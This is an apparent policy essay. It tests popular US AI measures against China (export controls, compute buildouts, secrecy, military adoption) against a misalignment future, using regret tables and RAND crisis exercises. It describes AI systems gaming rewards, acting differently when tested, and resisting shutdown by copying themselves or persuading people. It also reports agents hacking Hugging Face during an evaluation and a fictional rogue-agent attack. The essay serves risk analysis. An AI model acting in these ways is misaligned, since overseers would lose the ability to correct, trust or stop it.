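# Security measures that help in an AI rivalry with China but may do harm if misaligned AI is the main threat

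## No-regret measures and the two futures they are tested against

A no-regret measure is a policy that its supporters expect to be worth having however the future turns out. American officials and think tanks recommend several measures for advanced AI in this spirit: limits on selling the best chips to China, a large national buildout of computing power, lighter regulation, fast adoption of AI by the armed forces, and secrecy around the laboratories that build the strongest systems. The case for these measures starts from competition with China, but some researchers think AI systems that escape human control are a larger danger, whichever country built them. If these researchers are right, a measure that strengthens the United States against a rival might achieve nothing or make matters worse.

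### What "no-regret" and "robust" claim

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions when nobody can put reliable odds on the future. Planners write several contrasting scenarios, work out how every candidate policy would fare in each one, and favour the policies that do well across the set. The method suits advanced AI. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that nobody can know AI's exact trajectory, so officials should be ready to adapt their plans and should look for practical steps they can take now to reduce risks and "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness". It is harder to say whether a single step can do both.

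Regret, in this setting, is the gap between what a measure yields in a given future and what the best available measure would have yielded there:

regret of a measure in a future = value of the best available measure in that future − value of the measure itself in that future

Suppose a town does not know whether the coming decades will bring drought or floods. On an invented scale, a reservoir is worth 10 in the drought and 2 in the flood, a levee is worth 0 and 10, and mending the leaky water mains is worth 7 and 6. Mending the mains falls short of the best option by 3 in the drought and 4 in the flood, and these shortfalls are its regret. Strictly, a no-regret measure has zero regret in every future considered, and almost no measure meets that standard. In policy discussions, the term usually means a measure that people expect to be worth having in every future, as mending the mains is.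 "Low-regret" is a more careful label for a measure whose regret is small in every future but not zero. Similarly, a robust policy does acceptably well in every future, even if it is the best choice in none.

A measure can be regretted because it was wasteful or because it did harm. A levee that goes unused in a drought wastes money, but one that cuts the river off from the town's wells harms the town. The dispute over AI measures is mostly about harm, because critics fear that some of the popular measures would bring on a disaster that restraint might have avoided.

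### General intelligence, alignment and loss of control

Both futures involve AI more capable than people at most things. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes it to mean AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used a stricter definition, reported by the trade outlet MeriTalk, that requires systems to be as good as or better than people "across all cognitive domains". Superintelligence is AI far beyond that, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs.

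Some researchers expect the step from the first to the second to be short. AI that is good at AI research could help build a successor that is even better at it, and so on, in a cycle called an intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas change nothing until they have gone through procurement and production. Even so, the prospect was central to the American debate over technology controls by December 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026).

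An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers meant to give it, whether or not those goals are good, and misaligned if it pursues different ones. A system that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned, so a rival's aligned system can be as frightening as one's own misaligned one. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. Rendall and colleagues argue that people might be unable to switch off a superintelligent system, because it would have strong reasons to prevent this, whatever its aims, and could do so by spreading copies of itself through the internet or by persuading people to leave it running.

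### The rivalry future

In the rivalry future, the main danger is that a rival state, usually China, gains or uses a decisive advantage from advanced AI. The form such an advantage might take is largely conjecture. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Karl Mueller sorts the hopes of AGI's advocates into four kinds: military and cyber power that nobody else can withstand, defences that even a large nuclear strike could not get through, explosive economic growth, and tools that could manipulate a rival's political system. On this view, the front-runner's lead over the next competitor, measured in capability or in months, could decide the contest for good.

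The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is the most prominent official body raising this concern. Its top recommendation to Congress in 2024 was a national programme to reach AGI first, and its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's bid to control AI "from Wafer to Weights", meaning from chips to the learned numbers that make up a trained model. According to Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*, the commissioners also described Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure and influence campaigns that use AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in a 2024 essay. He feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent and urged the United States to stay well ahead.

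A less dramatic version of the rivalry future, in which American businesses come to depend on Chinese AI, does not require superintelligence. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with a second House committee, found that American businesses already widely use Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The two chairmen compared this to the case of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms firm whose cheap equipment small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012.

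The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, doubts that reaching AGI first would bring a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed state. A country that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones and however fast its economy grows. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States, yet it deters invasion. To overcome nuclear deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that destroys every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. The first strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse, and an enemy facing a missile shield could smuggle its bombs in instead. Fearon allows that AGI could help a state seize marginal territory, and that efforts to restore a weakened deterrent could be dangerous. If he is right, a measure that mainly provides a few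 months' lead achieves less than its supporters suppose.

People also disagree about whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not seem to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least publicly. They also observe that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls, which would be odd in an all-out race. The Commission's findings do not settle the question, because a government can want influence abroad and chips for its army without aiming at superintelligence.

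### The misalignment future

In the misalignment future, the main danger is AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend and that people cannot reliably stop, whichever country built them. Rendall and colleagues, an international-relations scholar and two philosophers, consider this the gravest danger of a race. They explain that developers commonly train systems with reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour that stands in for what the developers want, and that capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Good behaviour in training also doesn't show why a system behaves well, because many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour in use. Testing gives limited reassurance, because the strongest systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

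The next step in the argument is that resources and continued operation help a system reach almost any goal, so a misaligned system has reason to resist correction. Without being malicious or conscious, it could harm people as a by-product, much as the engineers in Stephen Hawking's comparison flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric project.

Rendall and colleagues argue that AI systems already break rules in pursuit of reward. They cite August 2026 reports by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had traced the attack to them, so the episode was serious rule-breaking but not loss of control.

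There are few expert estimates of how likely this future is, and they answer slightly different questions. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, 40 per cent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey took place three years before the Hugging Face incident, and people may still be able to stop a system that seeks power, so the figure is not a direct estimate of the odds of losing control. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in the same year, thought it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk to human survival was large or that there was none. Rendall and colleagues make a precautionary argument that, with so much at stake, even someone who thinks the danger is probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore it.

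Fearon is sceptical here too, though less so than his critics suggest. He sees little value in trying to define superintelligence, because by hypothesis nobody can yet conceive of it. He also warns that if analysts can assume it has any power that physics allows, they can imagine endless threats and defend against none of them. He prefers to ask what it could not do, such as foresee which line of attack a general will choose by tossing a coin in private. Rendall and colleagues take his remark about definition as a reason for discounting the threat, and reply that a thing can be hard to conceive of and still be probable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

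That reading goes further than Fearon, who writes that he has no considered views on the prospect of artificial entities with their own agency. The limits he describes also bear more on war between states than on the control of machines, since an AI system does not need to predict a coin toss to copy itself to another server. Mueller is blunter on a narrower point. He thinks that, at least in the near term, AI is unlikely to take control of military capabilities on a large scale and start wars by itself, and that this outcome can be avoided. Both wrote in 2025, so neither could take account of the events of the following summer.

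### Where the futures overlap

The dangers that define the two futures can occur together. An intelligence explosion that gave a state a decisive lead might also move too fast for that state to correct its own AI. Fear of falling behind a rival can make losing control of AI more likely. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were falling behind.

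Writers on each side accept part of the other's case. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that the United States could use some of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues count war and defeat by a rival among the three dangers of a race. Some dangers belong to neither future. Fearon worries most about individuals and small groups who use AI to obtain weapons of mass destruction or to spread distrust through a society. A policy could pass a test against both futures and still do nothing about these dangers.

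### Five measures and one question

Each of the five measures has an appeal that is easy to see from inside the rivalry future.

- Export controls on chips promise to hold China back directly. Developers need compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply, to train and run AI models, and the Commission attributes the gap in available compute chiefly to American restrictions, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).
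- National buildouts of data centres and power supply look like a way to purchase a lead, because for at least a decade more compute and data have brought steadily better AI.
- Lighter regulation promises speed at little public expense. Axios (2025) reported a broad bipartisan appetite for outcompeting China at a time when neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate AI much.
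- Fast military adoption has recent wars to recommend it. Early use of drones, as Fearon notes, helped Azerbaijan to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine to stymie Russian advances.
- Secrecy around laboratories protects model weights, and whoever copies the weights has the model. Mueller expects that if China chose to follow the leader closely instead of overtaking it, espionage against American AI research would be a priority for Beijing.

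Other proposals are designed from the start to help in both futures. Many rely on verification, which lets one party check that another is keeping to an agreed limit.

We ask of each of these measures, popular or not, whether it raises the risk of loss of control or adds to race pressure, which is the incentive to move faster or take less care because a competitor might get there first. We also ask who would act differently because of the measure, and how that change would reach the people who build the systems or the people who have to stop them.

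## How a scenario set makes a measure look safe in every future

Planners can find a measure robust only across the futures they chose to include. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Sullivan and Feldman (2026), includes eight, which makes it one of the more systematic attempts to plan American AI policy without relying on a forecast. Jake Sullivan was U.S. National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman is a law student who used to build AI systems for the government. They argue that every confident policy argument about AI depends on hidden assumptions, and that the United States could lose its lead if its strategy rests on the wrong ones.

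### Eight worlds from three questions

Sullivan and Feldman build their worlds from three questions, each with two possible answers.

- **AI progress.** AI either advances to superintelligence or reaches a plateau for an extended period. On the plateau it might be superb at mathematics or coding and still struggle with judgement or physical work.
- **Catching up.** Rivals either copy breakthroughs easily or find it slow and costly. They might copy by stealing model weights or by distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. Copying is hard if the best systems depend on hardware, data and experienced people that rivals lack.
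- **China's strategy.** China either races to build the most advanced systems or concentrates on putting existing AI to use, expecting to imitate American advances later.

Combining the answers gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds. The last column of the table lists the essay's proposals for keeping AI safe and under control in each world.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Proposals on safety and control |
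|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Work with China against loss of control, perhaps through mutual restraint |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Pace development so that safety keeps up |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Strengthen defences and keep the technology from rogue states and small groups |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build safeguards against loss of control and uncontrolled spread |
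| Five | Plateau | Hard | Racing | Worry less about loss of control and more about biological, cyber and military misuse |
| Six | Plateau | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and accountability |
| Seven | Plateau | Easy | Racing | Share safe versions of key systems widely |
| Eight | Plateau | Easy | Not racing | None specific |

The exercise does show that two popular measures, export controls and secrecy, are not robust even across futures that differ only in the pace of technology and the behaviour of China. In World One, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls as far as officials can enforce them, but in World Seven they think the same controls might in extreme cases hurt the United States. Chip controls would be almost useless in World Three if China had developed its own alternative to American computing hardware. Secrecy close to that of a weapons programme might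 be needed in World One but would bring little benefit in World Seven.

None of the three questions separates worlds where people can keep a superintelligent system aligned from worlds where they can't. Loss of control appears only as a risk for governments to manage inside some of the worlds. If alignment were a fourth question, planners would have to score every measure, including a huge computing buildout and a rapid military rollout, for worlds where alignment fails. Because it is only a risk to manage, they can add a measure for it, such as talks with Beijing, without rescoring the others. In World One, the essay considers both a "Manhattan Project 2.0", a vast and secret national effort like the one that built the atomic bomb, and an agreement with China to slow down. Sullivan and Feldman recognise that faster progress makes accidents more likely, but they don't describe a world in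 which the crash effort itself causes a disaster.

They come close to conceding the point in their closing pages. They write that if superintelligence turns out to be within reach, the possibility of a plateau will become irrelevant, and a new axis might distinguish beneficial from dangerous superintelligence. The matrix would still have eight worlds, four of them dangerous. But by then the United States might have spent years on buildouts and deployments that it chose using the old matrix. "Dangerous" is also ambiguous, because it could describe a system that escapes human control or an obedient system that serves a hostile government, and the two call for different measures.

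A planner who leaves alignment out of the scenarios has in effect assumed an answer to whether AI will be aligned, because alignment affects whether a measure works even if nobody can track it. The case for leaving it out is practical. Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to watch for movement along each axis, and agencies can follow Chinese investment or the speed at which rivals copy a new model. Alignment is much harder to observe, because tests give only limited reassurance.

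### The lists that come out

Sullivan and Feldman expect six priorities to hold across most of their worlds, although the importance of each would vary:

- compute, including chips, data centres and the energy to run them
- robotics and advanced manufacturing
- a strong industrial and scientific base, with basic research and skilled people
- risk management, to guard against accidents, misuse and loss of control
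- the spread of American AI systems abroad
- cooperation with allies and partners

They describe these priorities as elements of national power that a country is likely to need in most AI futures. Judging priorities by national power makes sense when the danger is a rival, but less so when the danger is the technology itself. More compute helps a country stay ahead of China, but it also lets developers train stronger systems sooner, whether or not they know how to control them.

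People who had loss of control in mind from the start produced a very different list. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a September 2025 meeting of about 80 officials, researchers and industry figures in the U.S. Capitol. The participants used "no-regrets" to mean actions that make the government better prepared without requiring confident predictions about AI. The report lists six options. The government could define the capabilities that matter for security and the signs that they are approaching, build its own capacity to test advanced models, and plan and rehearse for emergencies, including loss of control. It could also set up trusted channels for exchanging information with AI companies, create a hub to coordinate agencies, and work more closely with allies.

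This list has little in common with Sullivan and Feldman's apart from work with allies and a general concern with managing risk. It does not call for more compute or for the spread of American systems. Participants also doubted that a state-led Manhattan Project for AI was feasible, and thought it might be counterproductive, because AI research is mostly open, global and private. The report adds that efforts to promote adoption and competitiveness may increase exposure to misuse and loss of control.

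This list is biased too. The Federation organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology and supported the project financially. The options on the list are for discussion, and the participants did not individually endorse them. A meeting of chip-industry strategists would probably have produced something closer to Sullivan and Feldman's list.

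RAND researchers also use the label "no-regret". Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, reviewed existing strategy documents, set out six archetypal strategies and ended with several no-regret steps that a full national strategy could build on. Their main concern is that AI will sort countries into winners and losers as it enters business, government, education and the military. RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power* lists steps that Mazarr recommends elsewhere, without calling them no-regret. They include building AI expertise in the public sector, spreading skills through society, improving the information environment and cutting bureaucracy. The aim here is a more competitive society, rather than a larger stock of chips or better preparation for an emergency.

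Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, tries to combine the two kinds of list. He argues that nations compete over the net benefits of AI, meaning its gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. If damaging incidents become common, countries that handle them well gain an advantage. This is a good reason to expect risk management to help in the rivalry future too, but it does not show that the rest of a competitive programme is safe in the misalignment future.

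### A regret table with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the choice of futures. Suppose a government can choose a fast build, in which it expands AI as quickly as possible; holding, in which it doesn't expand; or a conditional build, in which it expands only while its systems pass safety tests. Holding has a value of zero in both futures, and the other values show how much better or worse each option is than holding.

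| Option | Value in rivalry | Value in misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Fast build | 10 | −20 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional build | 7 | −4 |

The best value is 10 in the rivalry future and 0 in the misalignment future, so the regrets are as follows.

| Option | Regret in rivalry | Regret in misalignment | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast build | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 − (−20) = 20 | 20 |
| Hold | 10 − 0 = 10 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 10 |
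| Conditional build | 10 − 7 = 3 | 0 − (−4) = 4 | 4 |

A cautious planner might choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, a rule known as minimax regret. Under this rule, the planner would choose the conditional build, although it is not the best option in either future.

Suppose the planner never thought of the misalignment future. The fast build then has zero regret, so it is a no-regret measure in the strict sense. Adding more futures need not change this. The planner could divide the rivalry future into eight versions, with different speeds of progress and different Chinese strategies, and the fast build would still have zero regret if it were best in each one. The test would look impressive, but the planner would have assumed in all eight futures that people stay in control.

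The minimax rule ignores probability, so it would recommend the conditional build even if the odds of misalignment were one in a million. Its recommendation can also change when someone adds an option that nobody should choose. Suppose the government also considers a reckless crash build worth 28 in rivalry and −30 in misalignment. The best value in rivalry is now 28, so the conditional build's largest regret rises to 21, while the fast build's stays at 20. The rule now recommends the fast build, even though the values of both options are unchanged.

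Expected value avoids both problems, but it needs a probability. Let *p* be the probability of the misalignment future:

fast build = 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*

conditional build = 7(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 7 − 11*p*

The fast build comes out ahead when 10 − 30*p* is greater than 7 − 11*p*, so *p* must be below 3/19, or about 16 per cent. The conditional build is best between that figure and about 64 per cent, and holding is best above 64 per cent. On these numbers, someone who is confident that misalignment is unlikely has a sound reason to prefer the fast build, but should defend it as a bet that misalignment is unlikely and not as a no-regret measure.

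### When a measure changes the odds

The calculation so far uses the same probability of misalignment whatever the government does. This is reasonable for a reservoir, which doesn't cause droughts, but doubtful for AI, because the government's choice affects how quickly and carefully people build the systems that might escape control.

Suppose that the probability of misalignment is 10 per cent. The fast build is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and the conditional build 7 − 1.1 = 5.9, so the fast build is better. But if the fast build itself raises the probability to 20 per cent, its value falls to 10 − 6 = 4. The conditional build leaves the probability at 10 per cent and is still worth 5.9, so it becomes the better choice. The fast build loses its advantage once it raises the probability above roughly 13.7 per cent, an increase of less than four percentage points.

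A measure can be better in every future and still leave the country worse off. A subsidy might improve the conditional build by one point in both futures, to 8 and −3, so that by the ordinary test nobody could regret it. But if the subsidy also sped up development enough to raise the probability of misalignment from 10 to 30 per cent, the build's expected value would fall from 5.9 to 8 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = 4.7. A regret table doesn't show this, because it compares measures within each future and leaves out how they change the probability of each future.

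The effect could also favour the fast build. Many supporters of a strong American lead believe that a careless rival would be more likely to build a misaligned system. A fast American build might therefore lower the probability of misalignment if it kept such a rival from reaching the frontier. If that probability were 20 per cent with a conditional build and 10 per cent with a fast one, the fast build would be worth 7 and the conditional build 4.8. The disagreement is therefore about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

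Sullivan and Feldman accept that policy can shape which future arrives, "at least on the margins". Export controls can make it harder to catch up, and Beijing's decision to race will depend partly on how it judges the pace of progress. If the United States reached superintelligence while China was not racing, they expect China would probably start almost overnight. They think the case for American restraint is somewhat stronger in World Four, where a push to the frontier might set off the uncontrolled spread described in World Three, but they warn that China could be racing in secret. So by their own reasoning, a policy can change which world the United States is in, but the matrix tests each policy as if the worlds were fixed.

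How much a government can change the odds depends partly on who sets the pace of AI development. Several participants at the meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists thought that the pressure came mainly from competition between AI companies, and that governments were mostly responding to it. If so, a national buildout might add less to the danger than its critics fear, and cancelling it might do less to reduce the danger. A measure that changed the companies' incentives could matter more than people would expect from its budget.

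### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed a method called robust decision making for problems in which people can't agree on how likely different futures are, or on how actions lead to results. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis backward. Normally analysts predict the future and then look for the best plan to meet it. In robust decision making they start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails. The work has four steps:

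1. The people who must decide agree on their goals, their options and what they are uncertain about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to test a plan under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions.
3. They use statistics to find out which conditions the failures have in common.
4. The decision-makers weigh the cost of fixing those weaknesses, revise the plan if that seems worthwhile, and repeat the process.

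A water agency in Southern California used the method to re-examine a plan that had ignored climate change. Its analysts tested the plan in 200 cases and counted it as a failure when costs were at least 20 per cent above the original estimate. The plan failed in 120 cases. The high costs came from a combination of less rain, less water seeping into the ground, and unexpectedly large effects of climate change on imported water. The agency then compared plans that it could adjust as conditions changed, and chose one with more recycling and more storage from wet years, which cut failures to 25.

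A second case shows how a result can depend on a quantity that analysts did not vary. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed a law to help insurers cover losses from very large terrorist attacks. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that without the law, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND's analysts varied 17 quantities, including these payments, and found that the law would save taxpayers money under a wide range of assumptions. Almost any other figure for the payments would have changed the two agencies' answer. Alignment is a similar quantity in the eight-world matrix, because it can reverse the result and the planners did not vary it.

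Robust decision making also offers a better question than whether a measure is "no-regret". Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what someone would have to believe to choose one option over another, which identifies claims that other people can examine and dispute. In the invented example, a supporter of the fast build has to believe that the probability of misalignment is below about 16 per cent. If the starting figure is 10 per cent, the supporter also has to believe that the fast build would add less than four percentage points to it.

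However, the method needs a model, which is hard to supply for AI. A water agency has rainfall records and knows how its own system works, but nobody has a tested model of how spending on data centres affects the odds of losing control of AI. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to the mix of munitions that the military should buy, and found one strategy that was robust over a wide range of plausible futures. But a stock of munitions is much easier to model than a superintelligent system. For now, analysts can use the method to organise their judgements about AI, but not to replace them.

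### How many futures are enough

Planners who are free to add futures could keep adding them until every measure fails in at least one. For example, a government testing centre might leak dangerous knowledge, and a crisis hotline might carry a lie that starts a war. A test that required a measure to succeed in every imaginable future would therefore be useless.

Robust decision making can accept a plan that fails in some futures. The California agency accepted one that still failed in 25 cases out of 200, because it knew what those cases had in common and judged that removing more of them was not worth the difficulty. The important questions are how a measure fails, how badly, and how believable the conditions are. It is reasonable to include a future if informed people take it seriously, if they can explain step by step how it would come about, and if including it might change the choice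 of measure. The misalignment future meets all three conditions, while few people would say that of a war caused by a hotline. Even Sullivan and Feldman treat loss of control as a serious danger in two of their worlds.

Research on planning methods is mixed on how much the choice of scenarios matters. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, tested this on the Lake Problem, a standard exercise about how much pollution a town can release before its lake suffers lasting damage. Different sets of scenarios changed the robustness scores considerably but barely changed the ranking of the options. Geressu, Siderius and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource developments to climate change scenarios*, designed water projects to be robust under different groups of climate scenarios and found that the designs differed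 in important ways.

The two results are compatible, because scenarios may matter less when analysts rank a fixed set of options than when they use the scenarios to design the options. But neither result makes it safe to leave out misalignment. Different climate scenarios mostly change how much water there is, whereas the misalignment future can turn a large benefit into a large loss. In the invented example, leaving out misalignment changes the fast build's largest regret from the highest of any option to the lowest.

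In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) questions whether such losses belong in the same table as ordinary gains. Cibralic argues that national leaders have special duties to their own citizens but also a duty to prevent grave harm to anyone. The risk of catastrophic and irreversible harm should therefore limit which strategies they may use to pursue national advantage. For example, a government that ruled out any option worth less than −10 in a plausible future would have to reject the fast build even if the probability of misalignment were only 1 per cent.

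This kind of limit protects against wishful probability estimates, but someone still has to decide which catastrophes count. The permanent totalitarian rule that Leopold Aschenbrenner fears would also be irreversible. Anyone who shares his fear would score holding far below zero in the rivalry future, so the same limit would rule out holding too. That would leave the conditional build, which would be worth choosing only if governments could make companies and armed forces respect the conditions.

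## What participants chose in a race exercise and in a rogue-AI exercise

Whether a government would put conditions on an AI buildout, and keep to them, depends partly on how officials act under pressure, and simulated crises offer some evidence of that. In RAND's Infinite Potential series, participants play the senior members of the U.S. National Security Council during an emergency involving advanced AI. In the Two Moonshots scenario, which resembles the rivalry future, China and an American company race to build AGI. In Robot Insurgency, which resembles the misalignment future, AI agents that nobody controls attack computer systems across the world. The shared format allows a rough comparison of what participants chose.

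### How the exercises work

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format in its account of Robot Insurgency. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and convenes the others as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President in a crisis. An expert briefs them, they discuss options their fictional staffs have drawn up, and they recommend a course of action. In a second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they decide again. The events take place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that has otherwise changed little. Notetakers record the questions participants struggled with and the capabilities and advance plans they wished they had.

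Fifty people in four groups played Robot Insurgency over two months starting in spring 2025. Seventeen were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted of 11 of the government participants. In another, none of the 12 members had served as a principal, and nine were junior analysts.

Six groups played Two Moonshots, or 60 to 96 people if the groups were the usual size. RAND's Rich Girven says participants in the wider series include policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders.

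### Choices in the race

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a separate report under the same series title, summarises the six runs of Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims that its system has reached AGI and asks for direct government support.

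Participants debated what was holding American companies back, and often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules. They also saw opportunities to give the laboratories proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. But they first had to judge whether the claims about AI were true. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly, and they wanted a framework for dealing with the companies as the technology became more powerful.

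Some of the options would have helped American developers while making a crisis with China harder to manage. How seriously participants took these options depended on how much they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain. Those who expected a large gain favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. In another race simulation, described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

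In the race scenario, participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or counter China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to sacrifice some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Both groups had heard the same briefing, so their existing beliefs about the technology's danger strongly influenced which measures they found sensible.

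### Choices in the rogue-AI attack

Robot Insurgency opens with a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks are under way worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators confirm that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's digital systems and taking control of factories, and their motives are unknown.

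Participants in every run first wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to mobilise against further Chinese moves, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China for a rogue AI's attack might therefore threaten the country whose help it needed most.

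Participants also looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever was to blame. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. "No-regret" has a narrower meaning here than in a national strategy, because participants knew that an attack had happened, even though they were unsure who was responsible.

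They lacked most of what they wanted to use. Their requests included:

- the ability to shut down particular machines and infrastructure without shutting down everything, in cooperation with the companies that make and run them
- experts and tools to capture and study an unfamiliar AI model quickly
- backup systems for finance, food and health care, and communications that the agents could not compromise
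- a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI, set up before any crisis
- weapons against the agents, ranging from the isolation of one data centre to electromagnetic pulses
- ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the emergency

Participants in the rogue-AI exercise disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Many also doubted that any response could succeed once the agents had spread so far, so they stressed preparation.

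### The two lists side by side

The table lists the main choices from Two Moonshots and how each would have affected the crisis in Robot Insurgency. These assessments are inferences from the two sets of results, not judgments by RAND's participants.

| Choice in Two Moonshots | Likely effect in Robot Insurgency | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capital investment in AI | Little difference | Stronger AI could help defenders, but more data centres would give the agents more places to run |
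| Looser energy rules | Little difference | Extra power helps only if it stays on when networks fail |
| Sensitive or classified data for laboratories | Hindrance | Agents that came from a laboratory, or broke into one, might reach the data |
| Moves against China that weaken crisis stability | Hindrance | All four groups wanted China's cooperation against the agents |
| An understanding with China | Help | Officials would already have contacts and some trust |
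| Ability to check claims about AI | Help | The same experts could study the agents and trace their origin |
| A framework for dealing with AI companies | Help | Shutdowns and analysis would need the companies' cooperation |

The verdict on capital investment is the easiest to dispute. In every run of Robot Insurgency, at least some participants thought defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI, and they wanted plans for continuing AI research during an attack. A supporter of the buildout could fairly say that money spent beforehand would pay for those defences. An opponent could answer that a rushed buildout makes agents more likely to escape. Robot Insurgency can't settle this, because it begins after the escape.

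Sharing classified data might also help if developers used it to build better cyberdefences. Whether sharing is beneficial overall depends on how well the laboratory is protected against its own AI systems as well as foreign spies.

Closer relations with companies could also make it harder for governments to act against them. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in the same format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks, and the state had funded the model's developer. Officials found it hard to act against the company because they would have had to admit a failure of oversight and damage a national asset. They also had to rely on the company's account of the risks. Washington might end up in the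 same position if it granted the American company's request in Two Moonshots. Shamir and colleagues add that public funding can give a government leverage to demand information, so the terms of the support matter.

Participants in Robot Insurgency wanted to be able to study an unfamiliar model quickly. That ability would also have helped participants in Two Moonshots judge whether the company had really built AGI. Stronger cyberdefences would help against both Chinese hackers and rogue agents. The requests common to both scenarios are mostly for knowledge and coordination, and none are for more computing power.

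### Small groups, scripted crises and free choices

Fifty people in four groups can't show what American officials in general would choose. For *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) later ran a scenario about an AI-designed virus ten times with 119 people, a better sample but still not a representative one. RAND says on its page for the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI that it has now run hundreds of simulations. Having more sessions makes patterns easier to spot, but many of them use different scenarios, and RAND chooses whom to invite.

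Participants' answers also depend on the script, because people mostly ask for whatever would solve the problem in front of them. Participants in the virus exercise gave top priority to biological surveillance and early warning, while those in Robot Insurgency, who faced an attack of unknown origin, wanted the attacker identified. A script can also remove a difficulty that would dominate a real crisis. In Robot Insurgency, investigators identify the culprit within a week, but a real rogue system might hide or leave evidence pointing to Beijing.

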